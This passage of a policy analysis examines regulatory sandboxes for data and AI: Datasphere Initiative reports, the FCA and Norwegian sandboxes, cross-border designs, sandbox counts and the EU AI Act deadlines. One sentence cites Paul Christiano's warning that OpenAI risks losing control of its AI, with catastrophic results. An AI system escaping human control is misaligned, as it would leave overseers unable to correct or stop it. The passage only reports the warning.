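Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry and other start-ups there raised more money. If the sandbox caused this, it would be a better argument for sandboxes than the gains of a few participants. But firms chose whether to apply and the FCA chose which to admit, so entry was not random. Industries with sandbox firms made up about 5% of the industries in the data but contained around half of the high-growth companies, so some of these industries may have been about to grow anyway.

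Neither study measured whether customers were better off or the financial system safer, and Cornelli's team said it was too early to tell. Data regulators should also be careful with these results because the FCA can give a firm a licence that investors understand, whereas a privacy regulator can usually offer only advice.

### Sandboxes for data

The Datasphere Initiative's main work on applying the idea to data is *Sandboxes for data* (2022), which it produced with support from Britain's digital ministry. Porciuncula led the writing with the consultant Maria Farrell, while colleagues and outside experts wrote the case studies. The acknowledgements credit de La Chapelle with "strategic support", so the report is better evidence of the organisation's views than of his. It presents sandboxes as a way to make the repeated adjustments that *Hello Datasphere* called for. A month after the report's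 release, the initiative asked an audience at Harvard for comments on the theory and the sandbox proposals together, according to its *Workshop on data governance and agile solutions across borders* (2022).

One of its examples is FutureFlow, a British start-up that looks for money laundering in transaction records from several banks. The banks replace customers' names with codes before sharing the records. FutureFlow spent about a year in the sandbox of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, and left in August 2020. It wanted to know which legal duties it had at each stage and whether the coded records counted as anonymous. It turned out that someone could still identify the customers, so the company and the regulator worked out security measures to reduce the risk.

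An operational sandbox is a secure environment where several parties can test new uses of pooled data. Health Data Research UK, a national institute, runs one where approved researchers can work with large health datasets. A hybrid sandbox both tests compliance with rules and gives access to data.

Regulatory sandboxes also vary a great deal among themselves, and the Datasphere Initiative compares them on three points:

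| | Low | High | Danger at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeway | The regulator only explains the rules | The regulator suspends some rules during the test | Customers lose protection |
| Link to future law | Findings feed into general debate | Findings lead directly to a proposed change | Companies shape the law before others have a say |
| Incentives | Advice and legal clarity | Money towards the firm's costs | The state wastes money or favours certain firms |

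The British privacy regulator can give firms moderate leeway. It cannot suspend the law, but it can tell a firm by letter that it does not plan to enforce a rule strictly during the test. Singapore's financial regulator can suspend its own rules and has also paid half of some firms' costs, up to 500,000 Singapore dollars.

Singapore's privacy regulator has gone furthest in using a sandbox to change the law. It started one in 2017 and had worked with almost thirty companies by the end of 2019. When they complained that the rules on using personal data to develop products were unclear, an industry-led committee spent about four months writing a new policy with the regulator. Privacy campaigners could object during the normal public consultation that followed, but companies had already helped to write the text. The initiative acknowledges this problem and says that more influence over the law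 does not necessarily make a sandbox better.

### How a cross-border sandbox would work

A cross-border sandbox is one that regulators or partners in more than one country run jointly. The initiative sets out six steps for creating one, and its health case illustrates them well. Medical researchers often send copies of patients' data to colleagues abroad. Privacy law may entitle a patient to have her data deleted, but deleting it is difficult once other teams have downloaded it.

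Suppose hospitals in Manchester and Toronto combine genetic and medical records to study a rare muscle disease, and a patient in Manchester withdraws. The six steps might go like this:

1. Choose partners and a problem. The British and Canadian privacy regulators are a plausible pair, since they have similar legal traditions and both countries have tried sandboxes for data. They ask researchers and patients what is going wrong, and settle on one question: what must a hospital abroad delete when a patient withdraws?
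2. Agree on goals. Each regulator says how far it can relax its rules, and whether it wants to explain the existing law or change it. They might plan to resolve three research projects' problems within two years.
3. Decide who takes part. The regulators make the decisions, perhaps with the health ministries. The hospitals bring the cases. Patient groups give advice but do not vote.
4. Settle the format, length and budget. A hybrid sandbox would suit this case. Researchers could analyse the records inside a secure system and take away only their results, so that there would be no copies in Toronto to track down.
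5. Plan for what could go wrong. The regulators hire people who understand genetics, decide who is liable for a leak, and make the hospitals accept binding safeguards.
6. Choose how to judge the result. They check whether both hospitals could follow the answer, whether other projects can use it, and whether either country should change its guidance or law.

Most of the practical improvement here comes from the secure system in the fourth step, which the hospitals could build without a sandbox. The regulators would add an answer to the legal question, including what to do about statistics that already include the patient's data. That answer would be useful, especially if hundreds of other projects face the same question.

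The patient might still have trouble enforcing it. If the Toronto hospital kept a copy anyway, the British regulator would probably need Canadian help to punish it. The initiative leaves open what binding international commitments the participants could make and how someone like her could enforce them. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula's earlier proposal to regulate the use of data had the same difficulty.

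Choosing partner countries for a sandbox is hard because those with the same rules hardly need one, and those whose rules differ too much will not agree on anything. The initiative looks for a "sweet spot" between the two. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it leaves out the worst conflicts, such as those between the United States, the European Union and China. The initiative also accepts that sandboxes may do little about localisation when a government's real aim is to help its own industry or give its police quick access to data.

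### Whether one exists

In May 2022 the initiative said that no cross-border regulatory sandbox for data was fully operating. The closest was a plan that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, had proposed in 2019. It would have let approved companies send personal data between countries with different privacy laws, but there was no news of it being put into practice. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand had signed a digital trade agreement in 2020 that mentions data sandboxes, but it only commits them to "endeavour to collaborate". Finance was further ahead. A network of more than 50 regulators had begun testing across borders, with two firms in its first group.

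At the launch of the report, Porciuncula asked for partners for pilot projects, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *What are sandboxes and how could they address cross-border data challenges?*. In December 2024, Adam Zable, a researcher who had been a fellow of the initiative for a year, counted around 19 national sandboxes for data and AI. He said there were also international ones but did not name any, and Porciuncula gave no example when she described cross-border sandboxes on the Holland & Knight podcast in February 2026. So it is unclear whether the kind of sandbox that the 2022 report was meant to design is running anywhere.

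### Cost and trust

Cost is one likely reason for slow progress. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and usually deal with one narrow problem at a time. The initiative hopes regulators in different countries can share the expense, and that a good solution to one case will apply to many others. But it expects a cross-border sandbox to need more money and staff than a national one. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites a World Bank finding that sandboxes help "the chosen few, not the many", while simpler advice services can reach far more small firms.

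De La Chapelle discussed these problems openly at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh on 16 December 2024. The IGF's *WS #35 Unlocking sandboxes for people and the planet* (2024) lists Porciuncula as moderator, but the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #35 Unlocking sandboxes for people and the planet* (2024) shows that de La Chapelle chaired the session. He saw sandboxes as a way to bring the multistakeholder approach, which he had long promoted internationally, into national rule-making.

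De La Chapelle told the audience that a sandbox could be slow and expensive, and that officials might hesitate because they would be blamed if it failed. A government with a majority in parliament can usually predict what will happen to a bill, but not what will come out of a sandbox. He called this an irony, since the purpose of a sandbox is to make the law more predictable. He also told a Nigerian official that there was no standard method.

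Sandboxes are hardest for small regulators to staff. Thiago Moraes of Brazil's data protection authority said that his innovation unit had four people, who also had to follow blockchain and several other technologies, so the authority had asked the UN Development Programme to help it bring in a university. Morine Amutorine of the Datasphere Initiative said that about 34 African countries had sandboxes, but more than 90% of the sandboxes were in finance.

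Companies have their own reasons to avoid sandboxes. Katerina Yordanova, a legal expert at the University of Leuven, said that firms in Eastern Europe fear that a regulator will later use what they reveal against them. They also worry about losing trade secrets. De La Chapelle suggested borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a buyer can inspect confidential accounts under strict conditions, though he acknowledged that it would be hard to stop people from using an idea once they had seen it.

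Porciuncula proposes repeated meetings as a remedy for distrust and explains why with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose a company and a regulator each get 3 points if the company is open and the regulator is lenient. If one is guarded and takes advantage of the other, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both are guarded, each gets 1. In a single meeting, each side does better by being guarded, whatever the other does.

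Suppose they meet again after each round with probability *p*, and one betrayal ends the trust for good. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total, while betrayal is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is 1/2 or more.

A company normally goes through a sandbox only once. The regulator runs sandboxes repeatedly with different companies, so its good behaviour only helps if new companies hear about it. This makes publicity more important than Porciuncula's account suggests. According to Zable, Norway's data protection authority handles publicity well. It makes a podcast about its sandbox, has paid consultants to evaluate it, and tells companies at the start that they will keep their intellectual property.

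De La Chapelle also warned that people pay too little attention to how a sandbox ends. Some companies will have spent months helping the regulator work out the solution while their competitors were outside the sandbox. In Britain, admission may have brought firms 15% more capital. A firm that the regulator turned away could reasonably complain, unless it also benefited from the wider growth that Hellmann's team found.

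## Data governance in AI development and sandboxes for AI

In 2024 the Datasphere Initiative began to apply its work on sandboxes to AI. It argues that governments should align their rules for AI and data more closely because AI depends so heavily on data. Its *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) calls data governance "the cornerstone of responsible and ethical AI development".

### What data governance covers

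Suppose a company trains an AI system to find tumours in chest X-rays. It has to decide:

- which X-rays to train on, since a system that learns from one city's patients may do worse elsewhere, and localisation rules may keep foreign X-rays out of reach
- what right it has to use them, such as the patients' consent or a licence from the hospital
- who can see them, including its engineers, a cloud company and any contractors abroad
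- how to protect the patients, perhaps by removing names or by training the system inside the hospital

These decisions affect how well the system works and whether it is legal, and they are hard to reverse. The 2025 report points out that developers cannot make a model "unlearn" personal data, although some privacy laws require it. This is the best argument for the initiative's claim, because a company that gets the data wrong may have to start again.

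But many risks arise after training. Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox called AI Airlock, which can test medical AI through discussion, then on patient data, and finally under supervision in a hospital. Real-world testing of a platform from the company Newton's Tree found that some users relied too much on the AI's answers. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) notes that earlier stages might have missed this problem. Better training data would not have solved it, and a more accurate system might make doctors less careful.

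Data governance covers even less of the risk from general-purpose AI. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) cites a warning from Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, that on its present course the company will still face too high a risk of losing control of its AI, with "catastrophic" results. OpenAI could hold a licence for every document it trains on and still have this problem. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may help, but someone still has to test what the finished model can do. Calling data governance a "cornerstone" is therefore reasonable for systems that work with personal records, but an exaggeration for AI in general.

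### What de La Chapelle said about AI

On 11 February 2025, the Datasphere Initiative and the International Chamber of Commerce held a meeting in Paris on AI sandboxes, alongside the French government's AI Action Summit. De La Chapelle closed the meeting and, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Advancing Global AI Governance*, called for more collaboration across sectors and for governments, businesses, civil society and academics to keep discussing how to govern AI.

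This is limited evidence of his views on AI. It applies his long-standing belief in multistakeholder governance to a new subject, but does not show which AI risks worried him or whether he thought data governance could deal with them. *Sandboxes for AI* lists him among the staff who worked on it, but the organisation takes sole responsibility for the text. The 2026 report does not list him.

### Why, when and how to use a sandbox for AI

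*Sandboxes for AI* began as a working paper for the first meeting of the Global Sandboxes Forum in July 2024. The initiative runs the forum so that officials, innovators and academics can compare their experience of sandboxes. The forum also offers to help governments design them, so the initiative has a stake in the method it recommends.

The report gives regulators three reasons to use sandboxes for AI: the technology changes faster than the law, it crosses borders and industries, and fixed rules leave officials little room to learn. The second reason supports sandboxes that several regulators run together, but the report says that most sandboxes are national and that countries rarely cooperate on them.

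A regulator can start a sandbox at different times:

- Before a rule exists: Brazil's data protection authority is testing how companies can explain automated decisions, while the country's legislators debate an AI law. Seventeen applicants, some of them international companies, sought a place, and the authority chose three projects.
- While officials are writing the rules: Singapore's regulators work with companies on AI guidance and adjust it when problems appear.
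- After a rule exists: Spain's sandbox helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

An expert the initiative consulted preferred the first option because it lets companies and officials shape the policy together. This carries the same risk of company influence as Singapore's privacy sandbox, and a government could also use a sandbox as an excuse to delay a binding law. The report's best answer is that product safety and data protection laws already apply to AI. This works for Brazil, where the privacy law lets people request a review of a fully automated decision, such as a refusal of credit, but it does not help with harms that no existing law covers.

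The report then divides the work into five phases:

1. Initiation, which the summary calls design: the regulator chooses a problem, checks that it has enough money and staff, and settles on a precise question.
2. Planning: it decides who is in charge, how to protect trade secrets and personal data, and what information to collect.
3. Execution: it selects the participants, supervises their tests and reviews progress, preferably every three months.
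4. Communication and engagement: throughout the sandbox, it keeps participants and the public informed and listens to complaints, perhaps through an ombudsman.
5. Closure and evaluation: it helps participants leave, examines what went wrong and publishes a final report.

This is a sensible plan but a lot of work for a small regulator, such as the Brazilian authority, whose innovation unit has four people. The suggested evaluation covers whether companies could follow the regulator's decisions and whether anyone used the findings, but it does not directly measure whether the AI system did less harm.

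### Whether AI sandboxes are multiplying

In January 2025 the initiative counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology, of which 59 were national. It classed 31 of the national ones as specific to AI, and found 23 countries planning or running at least one of these. By July 2026 it had 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. The number did not really triple, because the initiative had changed its counting rules:

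| | January 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI sandboxes | 31 | 90 |
| Level | National only | 72 national, 11 local, 7 multi-country |
| Role of AI | The explicit focus, at least in principle | May be one of several technologies |

The first count did not closely match its own rule. It included a Japanese sandbox for new technology of any kind and an Australian one for sharing consumer data. It also listed the French privacy regulator's work on AI in public services twice, once as its own sandbox and once as part of a larger one.

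The launch dates in the 2026 report allow a better comparison. Counted under the new rules, 69 AI sandboxes had started by the end of 2024. About 38 of the 59 additional sandboxes therefore come from the wider rules and a more thorough search, and 21 are new. That is still substantial growth of 30% in 17 months. The split is approximate because the first count included 11 sandboxes that had not yet opened. The new total also counts launches without subtracting closures.

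The figures by type also need checking. The report lists 49 regulatory, 23 operational and 18 hybrid sandboxes, but the Datasphere Initiative's launch statement gives 46, 15 and 13, which add up to only 74.

Even an accurate count of sandboxes would measure activity rather than results. Only five of the 31 sandboxes in the first count had published reports, though only seven had finished. A permanent sandbox, however, could run for years without publishing anything. The 2026 report finds that many sandboxes still do not publish their results systematically. The initiative recommends clear public reporting but cannot require it.

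### Why companies join or stay away

The 2026 report draws on case studies, desk research and expert discussions, including a session of the forum in April 2026. It lists companies' reasons but reports no company survey that would show how common each reason is.

Start-ups mainly want to know how the law applies to them, and hope that a place in a sandbox will impress investors. The report notes that at least 40% of firms that completed tests in the first group of Britain's financial sandbox raised money during the tests or soon afterwards. It does not compare them with similar firms outside the sandbox, so this is weaker evidence than the study by Cornelli and colleagues. Start-ups also value data, computing power and mentors they could not otherwise afford.

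Large companies already have lawyers, and are more interested in influencing standards or entering several markets at once. Meta, for example, used a Singaporean sandbox to ask whether its proposed way of measuring advertising would mean that a browser or phone maker counted as collecting personal data.

The report also finds several reasons to stay away:

- A sandbox takes staff and time. One person told the initiative that it "cannot just be a side hustle".
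- The usual worry about trade secrets may be greater with AI, because regulators often look closely at how a model works.
- A single regulator can usually answer only part of a company's legal questions.
- Informal advice may not lead to formal approval, and may count for nothing abroad.

The initiative suggests written terms on confidentiality, sandboxes with several regulators, and recognition of results across borders. The financial regulators of Britain and Singapore have made some progress towards cross-border recognition through a partnership on AI, which offers companies joint testing and access to sandboxes in both countries. It resembles the cross-border sandbox that the initiative proposed for data in 2022, but covers only finance.

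Sandboxes can also favour the companies that supply them. Nvidia provides computing power to sandboxes in Britain and Malaysia. The report acknowledges that sandboxes run by technology companies often draw users into long-term use of those companies' products. Yet it treats Google's AI Studio, where people can try Google's models, as an operational sandbox. AI Studio is closer to a product trial, and Google has funded the Datasphere Initiative.

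Some of the people who helped with the report have a stake in it, including the founder of NayaOne, which operates a British sandbox that the report praises, and an employee of Resaro, a testing company that it presents as a model. They know how these sandboxes work, but are unlikely to criticize them harshly.

### Norway's sandbox from entry to exit

Norway's data protection authority set up an AI sandbox in 2020, and the government made its funding permanent in 2023. The authority's staff interview every applicant. An outside group then helps judge whether each project would benefit the public. This group includes the country's equality ombud and Tekna, a union for graduates in technology and science. The authority's managers make the final choice.

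One participant, the cybersecurity company Secure Practice, wanted to assess how likely each employee of a business was to cause a security problem, so it could offer suitable training. Someone who often clicks on fake invoices might welcome the help, but would not want her boss to see the assessment. Secure Practice worked with the authority on anonymising the results and on a formal study of the privacy risks. According to the Datasphere Initiative, these measures ensured that nobody could directly identify an employee from the risk data.

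Another participant, Finterai, wanted to help banks detect money laundering. Criminals can spread transactions across several banks, but privacy rules prevent the banks from pooling their records. Finterai explored federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. The sandbox helped clarify who was responsible for what, how much data the system needed and how to secure it. The initiative says the design reduces false alarms, but gives no figures.

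The authority publishes a final report on each completed project. In 2023 it also used what it had learned to publish advice and checklists on how to be open with people about AI. The sandbox led to changes in products and official guidance, while privacy law stayed the same. Other companies can use the guidance too, so the sandbox gives the companies the authority selects less of an advantage.

Outside consultants evaluated the sandbox in 2023 and found that it met participants' needs and produced useful knowledge about AI and data protection. They recommended more technical expertise, faster project approval, more detailed final reports and a wider range of participants. The evaluation is better evidence than a count of sandboxes, but the authority arranged it itself. The findings, as the Datasphere Initiative describes them, do not show whether participants did better than similar companies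 that received ordinary advice.

The 2025 report also states that none of the sandboxes it studied had actively engaged civil society as a key participant. Norway is a partial exception, since a union helps assess the projects. But the initiative mentions no role for the employees whom Secure Practice planned to assess, and they had the most to lose. The initiative recommends including such people. In 2026 it promised future studies of sandboxes from civil society's point of view, but it published its study for companies first.

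### The EU's duty to set up sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in a shared one. Companies that choose to join can develop new AI systems there and test them, sometimes in real-world conditions.

A company that follows the sandbox's requirements in good faith has some protection from administrative fines. It can also obtain a report when it leaves, which the authorities must take "positively into account" when they later check its product. The EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated guide from the European Parliament's research service, explains that only official technical standards, known as harmonised standards, provide a presumption of compliance. The initiative's 2026 report therefore goes too far when it suggests that taking part in a sandbox may create a "formal presumption of regulatory compliance".

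Governments originally had until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the deadline to 2 August 2027. According to the law firm Garrigues, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

No member state is therefore late as of December 2026, but in August 2025 only Spain had a working sandbox, according to a count cited in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. The figures leave out one of the 27 member states and are now more than a year old. The initiative's map from July 2026 shows AI sandboxes in 14 EU countries, but it uses the wider counting rules, so some of these sandboxes may not satisfy the Act.

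Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, which must meet strict requirements under the Act. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency published guidelines based on the experience. They are especially useful because the technical standards are late. The EU published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026, and experts are still working on the rest.

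Marcelin warns that some countries will have more money and staff for sandboxes than others, and that companies may choose the least strict sandbox. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees this as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. But the principles would not be binding, so they could not stop a country from running a lenient sandbox.

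The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises the more basic objection that the Act's constant experimentation makes the rules less stable. The last-minute deadline change shows why companies might worry. However, the EU also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready, and nothing suggests that sandboxes caused the delay.

The new dates still leave companies little time for testing. The initiative says a company typically spends three to six months in a regulatory sandbox. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day, the first companies would leave between November 2027 and February 2028. The rules for many high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, so some companies would have to comply before they had finished testing.
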